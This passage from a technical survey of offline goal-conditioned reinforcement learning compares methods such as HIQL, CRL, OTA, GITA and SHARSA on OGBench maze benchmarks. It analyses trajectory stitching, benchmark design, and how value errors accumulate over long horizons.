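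Long routes are also a problem because a single swap joins only two trajectories. If the route to the goal runs through three regions and no recording covers more than one of them, the agent needs pieces of three trajectories, and no swapped example pairs that start with that goal. Ghugare and colleagues show in their appendix that allowing more switches between policies can add reachable goals and never removes any, but their algorithm makes only one switch. Swapping also doesn't favor short routes. It pairs the new goal with whatever action the recorded agent took, so the policy still copies detours in proportion to their frequency.

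### Sequence models with a value estimate

More recent work gives the imitating network an estimate of value as well as the goal. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, GCReinSL, and applies it to both RvS and the Decision Transformer. One network estimates the probability that the agent will reach the goal after each recorded action if it continues to behave as in the data. The policy learns to predict the action from the state, the goal and this probability. At test time, it receives the highest such probability among the recorded actions and outputs an action to match. The paper reports that GCReinSL outperforms both plain imitation and goal swapping on the split-region datasets.

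The GCReinSL paper's explanation of why this works relies on a probability that its estimator would not learn from exact states. The paper uses the same crossing, with a wrong exit added at the start. It assigns a probability of one half to reaching the goal after the right action and 0 after the wrong one, so a policy given one half as input will choose correctly. One half is correct for the pooled policy, but the estimator learns from goals that occur later on the same trajectory, and no trajectory leads from this start to this goal. With exact states, it would therefore estimate 0 for both actions, just as Monte Carlo learning gave S a value of 0. Any stitching GCReinSL does across regions must come from the networks' generalisation, since the estimates do not pass from one trajectory to another.

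QHyer, the 2026 method whose D4RL scores appeared earlier, shares this design and several authors. Lei and colleagues replace the return-to-go, which depends on how a whole trajectory ended, with a probability of reaching the goal that depends only on the state, the action and the goal. They estimate it with a normalising flow, a network that can compute exact probability densities. They found that this probability provided a signal distinguishing good from bad for 92% of recorded state-action pairs on the medium ant maze, compared with 25% for the return-to-go.

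QHyer estimates the highest value at each state using expectile regression, a form of curve fitting with unequal penalties. At a setting of 0.9, an estimate that is too low is penalized nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the fitted value moves from the average towards the top of what the recorded actions achieved. This solves half of the problem in the crossing example. At J, it picks out the exit to G, whose value plain averaging would mix with that of the exit to X. But S has only one recorded exit, with a Monte Carlo value of 0, so taking a maximum there changes nothing.

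On D4RL's large ant mazes, QHyer scored well below the leading TD methods. OGBench's giant ant maze, with recordings that each span at most four cells, is a better test of stitching. Start and goal can be 30 cells apart, so the longest routes need at least eight recordings. QHyer succeeded 70% of the time there, while Graph-Assisted Stitching, which searches a graph of recorded states for the shortest path, reached 88%.

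A score of 70% is hard to explain by chance regularities, and the estimator alone cannot account for it if it learned only from goals on the same trajectory, as the training objective describes. The network most likely generalises from the coordinates, treating places in roughly the right direction as closer to the goal. Lei and colleagues compare the overall score with Graph-Assisted Stitching's but do not test this explanation, which they could do by looking at goals that are close in a straight line but far away by any route through the maze.

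GCReinSL and QHyer are only partly imitation methods. Their policies learn by predicting recorded actions, exactly as RvS does, but they also choose the highest value, which imitation does not do. That choice amounts to one step of reinforcement learning, which evaluates the behaviour in the data and then picks the best action under that evaluation. Neither method updates one estimate from another, which is how TD learning carries value back from G through J to S. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *DaCe-DT*, on robot-arm tasks. They write that return-conditioned sequence models for many tasks still lack reliable stitching, and they correct the return-to-go with a value function trained by TD learning.

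## OGBench: mazes of three sizes and three kinds of data

Ghugare and colleagues kept D4RL's mazes and changed only the recordings, so they could attribute the failures of imitation to missing pairs of start and goal. In OGBench, Park and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale. They built versions of the maze task that differ in maze size, kind of recordings and robot body, so a researcher can change one of these and compare the scores.

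### How the tasks work

The agent is a point, an ant or a humanoid, with a state of 2, 29 or 69 numbers respectively. The medium and large layouts come from D4RL. The giant layout is new and twice the size of the large one. Its longest route takes at least about 600 steps for the point, 1,000 for the ant and 3,000 for the humanoid. A fourth layout contains teleporters with random exits and tests how well methods handle randomness.

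Park and colleagues recorded the data by sending the agent from waypoint to waypoint, as in D4RL, and adding random noise to every action. In the navigate data, the agent keeps walking to random goals for 1,000 steps or more. The stitch data consists of short runs to nearby goals, none longer than four maze cells, so the longest test routes require joining up to eight runs. In the explore data, the agent picks a new random direction every ten steps and moves with a lot of extra noise. Explore data exists only for the ant, and not in the giant maze.

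Each maze has five test pairs of start and goal, whose positions vary slightly between attempts. The agent receives a full state as its goal, including a pose, but it succeeds as soon as it is close enough to the goal's location. For tasks where the agent receives coordinates and joint angles as input, Park and colleagues trained each method eight times with different random seeds. They tested each policy at three points near the end of training, with 50 attempts per pair, so each score for these tasks in their 2024 results table averages 6,000 attempts.

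OGBench also set its difficulty deliberately, using the rule of thumb that each type of task should include at least one on which the best method then available succeeded in 20–30% of attempts. A low score in 2024 is therefore partly a result of the design, which was meant to leave room for better methods.

### The 2024 scores

Park and colleagues tested the same six methods here as on D4RL:

- GCBC copies the recorded action, given the state and the goal.
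- GCIVL learns the values of states with one-step TD updates that favour the best recorded outcomes.
- GCIQL does the same for the values of actions.
- QRL learns a distance between states that obeys the triangle inequality.
- CRL learns Monte Carlo values by telling states that came later on the same trajectory from random ones.
- HIQL learns values as GCIVL does, but uses one policy to choose a subgoal and another to reach it.

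The table gives success rates in the medium, large and giant mazes, in that order. Park and colleagues published these baselines in 2024 and left the maze figures unchanged in a later version of the paper. Newer methods have since surpassed many of them.

| Body and data | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate | 9 / 29 / 1 | 63 / 45 / 0 | 53 / 34 / 0 | 82 / 86 / 68 | 29 / 39 / 27 | 79 / 58 / 46 |
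| Point, stitch | 23 / 7 / 0 | 70 / 12 / 0 | 21 / 31 / 0 | 80 / 84 / 50 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 74 / 13 / 0 |
| Ant, navigate | 29 / 24 / 0 | 72 / 16 / 0 | 71 / 34 / 0 | 88 / 75 / 14 | 95 / 83 / 16 | 96 / 91 / 65 |
| Ant, stitch | 45 / 3 / 0 | 44 / 18 / 0 | 29 / 7 / 0 | 59 / 18 / 0 | 53 / 11 / 0 | 94 / 67 / 2 |
| Ant, explore (no giant) | 2 / 0 | 19 / 10 | 13 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 37 / 4 |
| Humanoid, navigate | 8 / 1 / 0 | 24 / 2 / 0 | 27 / 2 / 0 | 21 / 5 / 1 | 60 / 24 / 3 | 89 / 49 / 12 |
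| Humanoid, stitch | 29 / 6 / 0 | 12 / 1 / 0 | 12 / 0 / 0 | 18 / 3 / 0 | 36 / 4 / 0 | 88 / 28 / 3 |

With the ant and navigate data, HIQL's success rate falls from 96% in the medium maze to 91% in the large one and 65% in the giant one. CRL nearly matches HIQL in the medium maze but succeeds in only 16% of attempts in the giant one, where three of the other methods score 0.

When the ant's data is switched from navigate to stitch, which has short recordings, HIQL's score falls by 2 points to 94 in the medium maze, by 24 to 67 in the large one and by 63 to 2 in the giant one. Having to stitch therefore lowers the score more in larger mazes. A navigate recording is long enough to contain a complete test route, so a method can succeed with navigate data without stitching.

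The change of data lowers CRL's score more than HIQL's, from 95 to 53 in the medium maze and from 83 to 11 in the large one. Park and colleagues expected this, because CRL estimates behavioural values and HIQL aims at optimal ones. But HIQL's use of subgoals could explain the difference just as well. GCIVL and GCIQL also aim at optimal values but have no subgoals, and with the ant's short recordings their scores do not clearly hold up better than CRL's. In the medium maze GCIVL loses 39% of its score, CRL 44% and GCIQL 59%. The results for the point agent support Park and colleagues' explanation much better. CRL scores 0 on all three of the point agent's stitch datasets, while GCIVL gets 70% in the medium maze.

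In the medium maze, plain imitation (GCBC) does better with stitch data than with navigate data for all three bodies, which is surprising. With the ant, its success rate rises from 29% to 45%. This is probably because the agent wanders in the navigate recordings. If it will reach a certain place 600 steps later, it may currently be heading somewhere else, so its current action is a poor example of how to get there. In a four-cell run to a single goal, every later state lies more or less straight ahead. If this is right, switching datasets changes the quality of the examples as well as the need to stitch. The medium stitch task is also a weak test of stitching, since a method that can't join recordings succeeds almost half the time. GCBC's success there is very uneven. It reaches three of the five goals 65–70% of the time and another only 1% of the time, which looks more like lucky generalisation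 than a reliable ability.

Random movement is worse training data than the other two kinds. HIQL's scores drop to 37 and 4 on the explore datasets, even though these contain five times as many steps as the ant's other datasets.

Replacing the ant with the humanoid lowers HIQL's scores with navigate data to 89, 49 and 12. Most of the loss is in the larger mazes, so the humanoid's extra joints are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The humanoid also needs about three times as many steps as the ant to cover the same route, so every goal is further away in time.

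### What changes when the maze grows

It is tempting to read a row of the table as a measurement of planning over longer and longer distances. But a bigger maze has longer routes and, with stitch data, more joins per route, and several other things change along with it:

| | Ant, medium and large | Ant, giant | Humanoid, medium and large | Humanoid, giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps, navigate or stitch | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
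| Steps in one navigate recording | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Steps in one stitch recording | 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Steps allowed at test time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Discount factor in the 2024 tests | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The ant has a million recorded steps whatever the size of the maze. The giant maze is twice the size of the large one, so each part of it appears in about half as many steps. Thin coverage can greatly reduce success. When Park and colleagues removed the noise from the recorded actions in one of OGBench's robot-arm tasks, the arm visited fewer different states and success fell from 99% to 6%.

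The ant also has 1,000 steps to reach its goal in every maze. The longest route in the giant maze takes about 1,000 steps even without mistakes, so an ant that corrects a single wrong turn may still run out of time. In the large maze, where D4RL's longest task takes about 400 steps, it has time for a detour. Some of the ants that fail in the giant maze may therefore have reached the goal if given more steps.

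Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995 makes distant goals easier to handle, because the value of a state 1,000 steps from the goal rises from about 0.00004 to about 0.007. Without this change, the drop from large to giant might have been steeper.

Park and colleagues published the scripts that generate the recordings, so researchers could separate these effects. Within one maze, they could cut the runs to eight, four and two cells to vary the number of joins, or keep the run length fixed and vary the number of runs.

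Even within one maze, some routes are far harder than others. With stitch data in the large ant maze, HIQL's success ranges from 24% on one test pair to 94% on another, a wider gap than between its averages in the medium and large mazes. GCIVL and QRL both average 18% there, and most of their successes come from the same pair, on which they score 69% and 73%. GCIVL fails completely on three of the other four pairs. Sorting the attempts by route length and number of joins would therefore be more informative about long-range planning than sorting them by maze.

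Mazes of every size also share a limit: the agent trains and is tested in the same maze. Only the combination of start and goal is new at test time. The agent never has to work out where the walls are in a new place, because the recordings come from the same corridors and the network has a million training updates in which to learn them. The agent may well be planning, but the test does not show whether it could plan a route through an unfamiliar maze from a map. To test that, researchers would have to train on some layouts and test on others.

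### Why a point can do worse than an ant

Some methods succeed less often with the point than with the ant, although the point should be easier to steer because it goes wherever the policy pushes it, while the ant has to walk. With navigate data, HIQL succeeds 58% of the time with the point and 91% with the ant in the large maze, and CRL succeeds 29% and 95% of the time in the medium maze. Park and colleagues list this as an open question. They also ask why QRL is so far ahead of the other methods only on PointMaze. With stitch data in the giant maze, QRL gets the point to its goal 50% of the time, and every other method scores 0.

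Some of the difference may come from the noise in the recorded actions, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the point and 0.2 for the ant's navigate and stitch data. More noise widens the data's coverage but makes each recorded action worse to imitate.

The policies also rely on the recordings to different degrees. GCIQL, QRL and CRL train a policy to choose actions with high estimated values, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Park and colleagues tuned this penalty separately for each body, making it a hundred times weaker for the point than for the ant with GCIQL, ten times weaker with QRL and about three times weaker with CRL. An ant has to stay close to the recorded actions to keep walking, and those actions also tend to carry it along the corridors. The point's policy depends more on the value estimates, so their errors do more harm. This would help explain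 QRL's lead if its distances are more accurate than the other methods' values. But the weaker penalty can't fully explain why methods do worse with the point, because HIQL also does worse with it, despite training its policies by weighted imitation with the same setting for both bodies.

The point may get stuck. On one of the large maze's five pairs, QRL averages 40% with a standard deviation of 50 across the eight training runs, so some of the trained policies nearly always reach the goal and the others almost never do. The policies act without randomness during the maze tests. If a policy pushes the point into a wall and the point doesn't move, the policy chooses the same push again. An ant in the same position keeps moving its legs, so its state keeps changing and it has some chance of working itself free. In OGBench's drawing tasks, Park and colleagues let the policy act with some randomness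 because it helped keep the agent from getting stuck. Adding a little noise to the point's actions at test time would be a simple way to check this explanation.

### Mazes seen through a camera

The ant and humanoid mazes also come in versions where the agent receives only a 64-by-64-pixel colour image from a camera that shows the robot from outside. The agent gets no coordinates or joint angles and has to infer both from the image. Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the agent can tell where it is. They trained each method only four times on these versions, so the scores average half as many runs as on the other versions.

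Most of the six methods do much worse with images than with coordinates. With navigate data in the medium ant maze, GCIVL falls from 72% to 22% and QRL from 88% to 0%. HIQL still scores 93% there, but only 53% in the large maze and 6% in the giant one. CRL is the exception, scoring 94%, 84% and 47% in the medium, large and giant mazes. Park and colleagues attribute its robustness to its training objective, which amounts to learning a good representation of states. That explains why CRL loses little, but not why its score in the giant maze is three times as high with images as with coordinates. Perhaps the coloured floor makes distant places easier to tell apart than two slowly changing coordinates do.

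With stitch data and images, no method gets the ant to its goal in the giant maze. HIQL scores 87% in the medium maze and 28% in the large one. GCBC scores 67% and 24%, better than it does from coordinates. With explore data, all six methods score 0 in the medium and large mazes.

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, argue that HIQL is weak with images because its upper policy outputs a compressed code for the subgoal, and a badly organised code makes good subgoals hard to predict. They train the network that produces the code to give similar outputs for related inputs, such as the current state, a state some steps later and altered copies of the images. A further loss term keeps the codes spread out, which prevents the network from giving every input the same code.

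They also object that HIQL's policies can only represent a single bell curve of possible outputs. If the recordings contain two good ways round an obstacle, the centre of that curve may lie between them, where there is no route. Their replacement can represent several peaks and still produces an output in one pass through the network. They report strong results on OGBench with both coordinate and image inputs.

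With image observations, none of the six methods exceeds 1% success in any humanoid maze, even with navigate data. A single image does not show how fast the limbs are moving, information the robot needs to keep its balance. Park and colleagues think that supplying several consecutive frames would help.

### The giant mazes in 2026

When OGBench came out, Park and colleagues listed the giant humanoid maze among the tasks on which no method achieved more than a trivial score. They estimated from the easier mazes that it had enough data, and later methods have proved them right. With navigate data, OTA (Ahn and colleagues, 2025) reaches 91% on the giant humanoid maze, compared with 12% for HIQL.

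OTA keeps HIQL's two policies but changes how it learns the values that guide the choice of subgoals. It updates each state's value from the state *k* steps later in the recording, rather than from the next state, and discounts the whole jump as one step. With *k* = 10, a goal 1,000 steps away is only 100 jumps away. The goal's value at that distance is then much larger relative to the network's errors, and it takes fewer updates to propagate back from the goal.

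A large *k* has a cost, however, as Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, show. Suppose the agent is *d* steps from the goal and considers a subgoal Δ steps closer. With a reward of −1 per jump, moving to the subgoal raises the value by approximately

γ^((*d* − Δ)/*k*) × (1 − γ^(Δ/*k*)) / (1 − γ)

The first factor shrinks when the goal is far away, and a larger *k* counteracts this. The fraction that follows shrinks when *k* is large, because the agent and the subgoal then lie only a small part of a jump apart. Take a discount factor of 0.99 and a subgoal 25 steps closer:

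| Distance to goal | Rise in value, *k* = 1 | Rise in value, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.93 |

For the nearby goal, single steps give a signal more than four times as strong, but for the distant one they give almost none, and jumps of ten steps restore it. When the subgoal is close, the best *k* is about −*d* ln γ, or roughly 1 for a goal 100 steps away and 10 for one 1,000 steps away. The formula assumes the agent always takes the shortest path, but Dutenhefner and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They measured how well the rise in value tracked actual progress towards the goal, and the best *k* grew with distance in every maze they examined.

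Their own method, GITA, trains one value network across many time scales instead of choosing a single *k*. It draws *k* at random for each training example, usually small but occasionally large, and gives it to the network as an extra input. To train the upper policy, GITA takes a recorded subgoal and calculates the rise in value at each of several scales. It converts each rise into a weight that grows exponentially with the rise, then averages the weights. The policy imitates subgoals with high average weights most strongly. A scale at which the subgoal and the current state have nearly equal values contributes a neutral weight of about 1, so the scale with the clearest signal dominates the average.

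The next table compares OTA and GITA with the best of the six earlier methods in each giant maze.

| Giant maze | Best 2024 baseline | OTA | GITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate | 68 (QRL) | 72 | 80 |
| Ant, navigate | 65 (HIQL) | 70 | 78 |
| Humanoid, navigate | 12 (HIQL) | 91 | 89 |
| Point, stitch | 50 (QRL) | 44 | 60 |
| Ant, stitch | 2 (HIQL) | 29 | 38 |
| Humanoid, stitch | 3 (HIQL) | 61 | 63 |
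| Ant with images, navigate | 47 (CRL) | 8 | 21 |
| Ant with images, stitch | 0 (all) | 2 | 7 |

These may not be the best scores to date, because Dutenhefner and colleagues did not compare GITA with methods that search a graph or generate whole paths. With the ant's stitch data, Graph-Assisted Stitching reaches 88% and QHyer 70%, both far above GITA. With explore data, the large maze is the hardest. GITA scores 72% there and OTA 62%, up from a best of 10% in 2024. Small differences between scores may not be reliable, because GITA scored 87% on the same explore task in a second set of eight training runs, which Dutenhefner and colleagues used to compare variants of their method.

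Comparing HIQL and OTA is informative because both use the same two-policy arrangement. Under HIQL, the humanoid scored 89% in the medium maze, so it could already walk. It failed in the giant maze mostly because the values for distant goals were too poor for picking good subgoals. Many of the low scores of 2024 therefore came more from a weak long-distance signal than from an inability to walk or to use the recordings.

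The new results also show that a bigger maze is not always harder. With navigate data, GITA gets the humanoid to its goal 73% of the time in the large maze and 89% in the giant one. With stitch data, it scores 51% and 63%. OTA also does better in the giant maze with both kinds of data. The giant maze has twice as many recorded steps. They are spread over twice the area, but walking is the same skill everywhere, so the humanoid has twice as many examples to learn it from. The choice of test routes may matter too. On one route in the large maze, no 2024 method using navigate data got the humanoid to its goal more than 2% of the time.

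With coordinates and joint angles as input, every giant maze now has a method that succeeds at least 60% of the time. The versions with camera images are still largely unsolved. In the giant ant maze with images, the best scores are GITA's 7% with stitch data and CRL's 47%, from 2024, with navigate data. Dutenhefner and colleagues did not test the humanoid with images or the ant with images and explore data, where the 2024 methods failed almost completely. They also did not test AntSoccer, in which the ant has to dribble a ball. In its medium maze, the best 2024 success rates were 13% with navigate data and 4% with stitch data, in which some recordings show the ant walking without the ball and others show it dribbling.

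## One-step value backups and the billion-transition test

In 2024, GCIVL and GCIQL scored 0 in every giant OGBench maze where the agent receives coordinates, even when the recordings were long enough to contain a whole test route. Both methods learn by one-step TD updates, also called backups because each one carries value from a state back to the state before it. These updates solved the crossing at J perfectly, so a plausible explanation for the zeros was that the giant mazes needed more data. A 2025 experiment tested this with up to a billion recorded steps.

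### Choosing among recorded actions

GCIQL is short for goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning. It trains two networks, *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) for the value of taking action *a* in state *s* when the goal is *g*, and *V*(*s*, *g*) for the value of the state itself. For each recorded step from *s* to *s*′ with reward *r*, it reduces two losses:

(*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) − *r* − γ*V*(*s*′, *g*))²

|κ − 1(*u* < 0)| *u*², where *u* = *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) − *V*(*s*, *g*)

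The first loss makes the value of an action match the discounted value of the state it led to. The second pulls the state's value towards the values of the recorded actions. The term 1(*u* < 0) equals 1 if *u* is negative and 0 otherwise, so an error has weight κ when *V* is too low and 1 − κ when it is too high. The expectile κ lies between 0.5 and 1.

GCIQL evaluates only recorded actions when it learns values. Setting *V* to the highest *Q* over all possible actions would be simpler, but it is unsafe with fixed data. An ant's action is eight numbers, and the recordings contain almost none of the possible combinations at any given place. The network still outputs a value for every combination, and the maximum selects those whose values are far too high. Because the agent can't try these actions and correct the error, it remains and enters the target for the previous state.

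Suppose half the recordings that leave J go to G, with a target of 0.9, and half go to X, with a target of 0. The loss is smallest where κ(0.9 − *V*) = (1 − κ)*V*, which gives *V* = 0.9κ:

| Expectile κ | Fitted value of J |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |

The result is the plain average when κ is 0.5 and approaches the maximum as κ approaches 1. The fitted value also depends on how common the good exit is. If only one recording in ten turns towards G, setting κ to 0.9 gives a value of 0.45. Raising κ further would help, but it would also let a few overestimated targets dominate.

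A robot's exact state almost never recurs, so nearly every state has just one recorded action. A choice between actions arises only because the network generalises across nearby states, which makes recordings that turn left and right at nearly the same place act as competing targets.

GCIVL fits *V*(*s*, *g*) directly to *r* + γ*V*(*s*′, *g*), without *Q*, using the same unequal weights. This requires one fewer network, but the fit doesn't separate good choices from lucky outcomes, which matters when the same action can lead to different places. Its policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that raised the value.

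### Errors that travel backwards

With an expectile of 0.9, J's value is 0.81 instead of 0.9. This error carries back to the state S, one step earlier, which gets 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 instead of 0.81. Each additional junction on the route where half the recordings take a worthless exit reduces the value by another tenth. After ten such junctions, 35% of the correct value is left, or less than 3% with an expectile of 0.7.

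At a discount factor of 0.99, each junction lowers a route's value about as much as ten extra steps would, so the agent may prefer a longer route without junctions to a shorter one with several. Wrong turns do less harm in real mazes than in this example, because they usually delay the agent without making the goal unreachable.

Network error comes on top of that. Suppose that every fitted value misses its target by ε, always in the same direction. One backup from the goal the error is ε, two backups away it is ε + γε, and after *d* backups it is

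ε(1 − γ^*d*) / (1 − γ)

For a goal 3,000 steps away and a discount factor of 0.999, this comes to about 950ε. That is a worst case, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and an error shared by two neighbouring states does not affect the choice between them. More recordings can make each fit more accurate, but they don't shorten the chain, because each target still comes from the network's own estimate of the next state's value.

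In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors accumulate this way in practice, using a task that resembles a combination lock. The states form a row, and each has two possible actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The network receives each state as an arbitrary string of bits, so it can't generalise from neighbouring states. The reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the last state.

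The experiment compared ordinary one-step learning with a version that uses 64-step targets, which sum the rewards over 64 recorded steps and add the estimated value of the state reached. For a lock with 4,096 states, this shortens the chain of backups from about 4,000 to 64. The correct values are the same for both versions, so neither has a harder function to learn. Each version trained on data that suited it.

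As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version's success fell faster. Both versions matched their targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the end. This means the targets themselves were wrong. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower changes to the targets made little or no difference.

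Each of the lock's 64-step recordings contains only correct actions or only wrong ones, whereas recordings of a robot in a maze mix the two. This difference makes multi-step targets look better on the lock than they would in a maze.

### A billion recorded steps

The main experiment used four of the hardest OGBench-style tasks. One was the giant humanoid maze, and in the other three a robot arm had to solve a 20-button puzzle, solve a 24-button puzzle, or move eight cubes into place. Park and colleagues generated up to a billion steps for each task with OGBench's own scripts. The maze data are the navigate type, recorded in runs of 4,000 steps, which is longer than the longest test route. The experiment therefore tests learning over a long horizon and provides little evidence about joining short recordings.

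They also removed several other difficulties. The agent received coordinates and joint angles instead of images, and in the maze the goal was just a location. The discount factor was 0.999. Each network had four layers of 1,024 units and trained for five million updates of 1,024 examples each, or about five passes over a billion steps. Each score is the average of four training runs.

The first tests used four standard methods: Flow BC, SAC+BC, GCIQL and the Monte Carlo method CRL. Flow BC is goal-conditioned imitation with a network that can represent several different good actions. SAC+BC learns values by one-step TD updates, using the policy's own next action in the target, and penalises the policy for deviating from the recorded actions. The lower five rows of the table show methods that shorten the horizon.

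| Success rate (%) | Humanoid maze, 1 million steps | 10 million | 100 million | 20 buttons, 1 billion | 24 buttons, 1 billion | Eight cubes, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GCIQL | 1 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| CRL | 40 | 84 | 76 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| SAC+BC | 3 | 25 | 36 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-step SAC+BC | 1 | 82 | 91 | 71 | 36 | 0 |
| Hierarchical flow BC | 9 | 22 | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
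| HIQL | 27 | 67 | 76 | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| SHARSA | 24 | 65 | 53 | 96 | 71 | 21 |
| Double SHARSA | 53 | 85 | 68 | 98 | 72 | 16 |

In the maze, GCIQL stopped improving at 17%. Going from 100 million steps to a billion hardly helped any method. On the first three of the five test routes, no method's average success changed by more than 9 points. The puzzle scores can average very uneven results. With 20 buttons, GCIQL's 19% is the average of 97% success on one test goal and none on the other four.

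CRL did far better than the one-step methods in the maze. Park and colleagues see this as partial support for their explanation, because CRL has no chain of backups in which errors could accumulate. But CRL was unreliable. At 100 million steps, its score had a standard deviation of 39 points across four training runs, so at least one run probably failed.

CRL's first score was 40% with a million steps, whereas it scored 3% with four million in the original OGBench tests. The new tests used five times as many updates, a higher discount factor and a simpler goal, so a fair part of the giant humanoid maze's apparent difficulty came from the settings.

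### Could something else be the cause?

To check whether the data covered the tasks, Park and colleagues trained the standard methods with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same scripts. Success generally rose with more data, as expected if the data covered the tasks. For the maze, the best evidence of coverage is that one of the other methods achieved 91% success.

They then tried to improve SAC+BC's performance with the full billion steps. They made the networks up to 35 times larger, reaching 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. They tried transformers, a more expressive policy and ten value networks instead of two. They also varied the regularisation, learning rate, target update speed and batch size, and trained for five times as long. None of these changes worked as well across the four tasks as shortening the horizon.

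The case is weaker for the maze than for the other tasks. Regularisation, larger batches and longer training all improved SAC+BC in the maze but did little for the button and cube tasks. One-step learning in the maze may be very slow and inefficient without having reached its limit. Park and colleagues allow for this by counting the need for an impractical amount of computation as a failure to scale.

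Another 2025 result also suggests that a lack of data did not hold back the one-step methods. OTA, which backs up values over multiple steps at a time, reached its 91% in this maze with OGBench's standard dataset of four million steps.

### Longer steps for values and policies

Multi-step SAC+BC uses targets like those in the lock experiment, each spanning 50 steps in the maze, so a value passes through about 60 backups to cover 3,000 steps. The only other change is the strength of the penalty for leaving the recorded actions, which Park and colleagues tuned for each version. With 100 million steps, success in the maze rose from 36% to 91%.

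A state 3,000 steps from the goal has the same discounted value under both versions, about 0.05, so the improvement must come from the shorter chain of backups rather than slower decay. On a dataset of only a million steps, however, multi-step SAC+BC scored 1%. It had reached 11% early in training, so it probably overfitted.

Distant goals can also be hard for a policy to reach, even with perfect values, because the right action depends on the layout of the whole maze. The second remedy is a hierarchy, in which an upper policy selects a subgoal 50 steps ahead and a lower policy selects actions to reach it. Adding a hierarchy to plain imitation raised success from 6% to 27% in the maze and from 0% to 27% with the cubes, but made little difference on the puzzles. HIQL, which still learns its values one step at a time, reached 76% in the maze.

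SHARSA combines both remedies. The name stands for state, high-level action, reward, state, high-level action, where the high-level action is the choice of a subgoal. It works as follows:

1. The upper policy learns to imitate which states the recorded agent reached 50 steps later on its way to a goal, and the lower policy learns which actions took it there.
2. A value network learns, with 50-step targets, how good each subgoal is for reaching the final goal.
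3. At test time, the upper policy proposes 32 subgoals, and the agent adopts the one with the highest value.
4. The lower policy then picks an action towards that subgoal.

Double SHARSA repeats the selection one level down, drawing 32 actions and taking the best. In both versions, the values are plain averages over what the recorded agent did next. Replacing the average with an expectile of 0.7 or 0.9 did not improve results. Choosing the best of 32 proposals seems to provide enough selection for these tasks.

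Park and colleagues report that SHARSA and double SHARSA were the only methods to achieve nontrivial performance on all four tasks. In the maze, double SHARSA had the highest score with 1 million steps and, narrowly, with 10 million. But both methods scored lower with 100 million steps than with 10 million, and at 100 million they trailed multi-step SAC+BC, which has a single policy and no subgoals. With enough data, the length of the chain of value backups seems to matter more in this maze than whether the policy is split in two.

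As Park and colleagues point out in *Transitive RL*, multi-step targets only divide the number of backups by a constant, so a route ten times as long still needs ten times as many. Longer steps also have a drawback, because the target reflects whatever the recorded agent did in between, good or bad.

### Can short segments hide the right choice?

Nidadala and Guthi raise a more basic objection in a theoretical paper, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026). They argue that learning from fixed-length segments can make a good policy indistinguishable from a bad one, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

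In their simplest example, the agent chooses left or right at the start. Both actions lead to the same corridor, where it has no further choices. At the end, it receives 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. Suppose the learner sees only segments that begin after the first choice and stop before the end. These segments are identical whether the agent went left or right, so no algorithm could learn from them to go left.

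The argument is sound, but it depends on two conditions that the usual maze tests do not meet. First, the corridor's states must not reveal whether the agent initially went left or right. But in a maze with fully observed states, two actions that lead to the same state have the same future. Second, the segments must leave out the choice itself, but the methods above train on segments starting at every recorded step.

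These methods also account for what happens after a segment ends by adding the estimated value of its last state, which carries information back from further on. Ordinary TD learning is the extreme case, with segments of a single step, and it still finds the shortest route given a table of values and enough data. Another of Nidadala and Guthi's examples, in which tempting early rewards lead to a large penalty later, depends on leaving out this final value. The example also doesn't apply to a maze that rewards only arrival, because there are no early rewards.

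In their remaining example, which is more relevant to mazes, two branches lead to different outcomes but look the same in the learner's representation. This could happen in a maze seen through a camera if two corridors looked alike, which is one reason OGBench colours its floors.

Multi-step targets have a related weakness. Trajectory 1 runs S, J, X and trajectory 2 runs Y, J, G, so they cross at J. Two-step targets update the value of S only from X, which leaves it at 0, whereas one-step learning raised it to 0.81 through J. The information needed to link S to G is still in the data, since both segments pass through J, but the two-step update skips J no matter how many such recordings there are.

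The damage is limited in longer recordings. With 50-step targets, a segment starting exactly 50 steps before a junction uses the junction's full value in its target. Only the targets for states between that starting point and the junction depend on the recorded turn. If other recordings turn the right way there, the values of those states are merely too low. The navigate data contain many turns in every direction, so the billion-step experiment hardly tests this weakness. Short recordings, or recordings that always turn the same way, would test it better.

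### Rewards along the way

Another option is to keep one-step backups and give them a stronger signal. In *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tested how sensitive sparse-reward values are to small errors. They calculated exact values along five expert routes in the giant ant maze, then added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05% of the value at every backup. Far from the goal, the values became so noisy that they often fell as the ant made progress.

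A rough calculation shows why. With −1/0 rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, the value of a distant state is close to −100, so a 0.05% error is about 0.05. One step of progress changes the value by about the same amount when the goal is 300 steps away.

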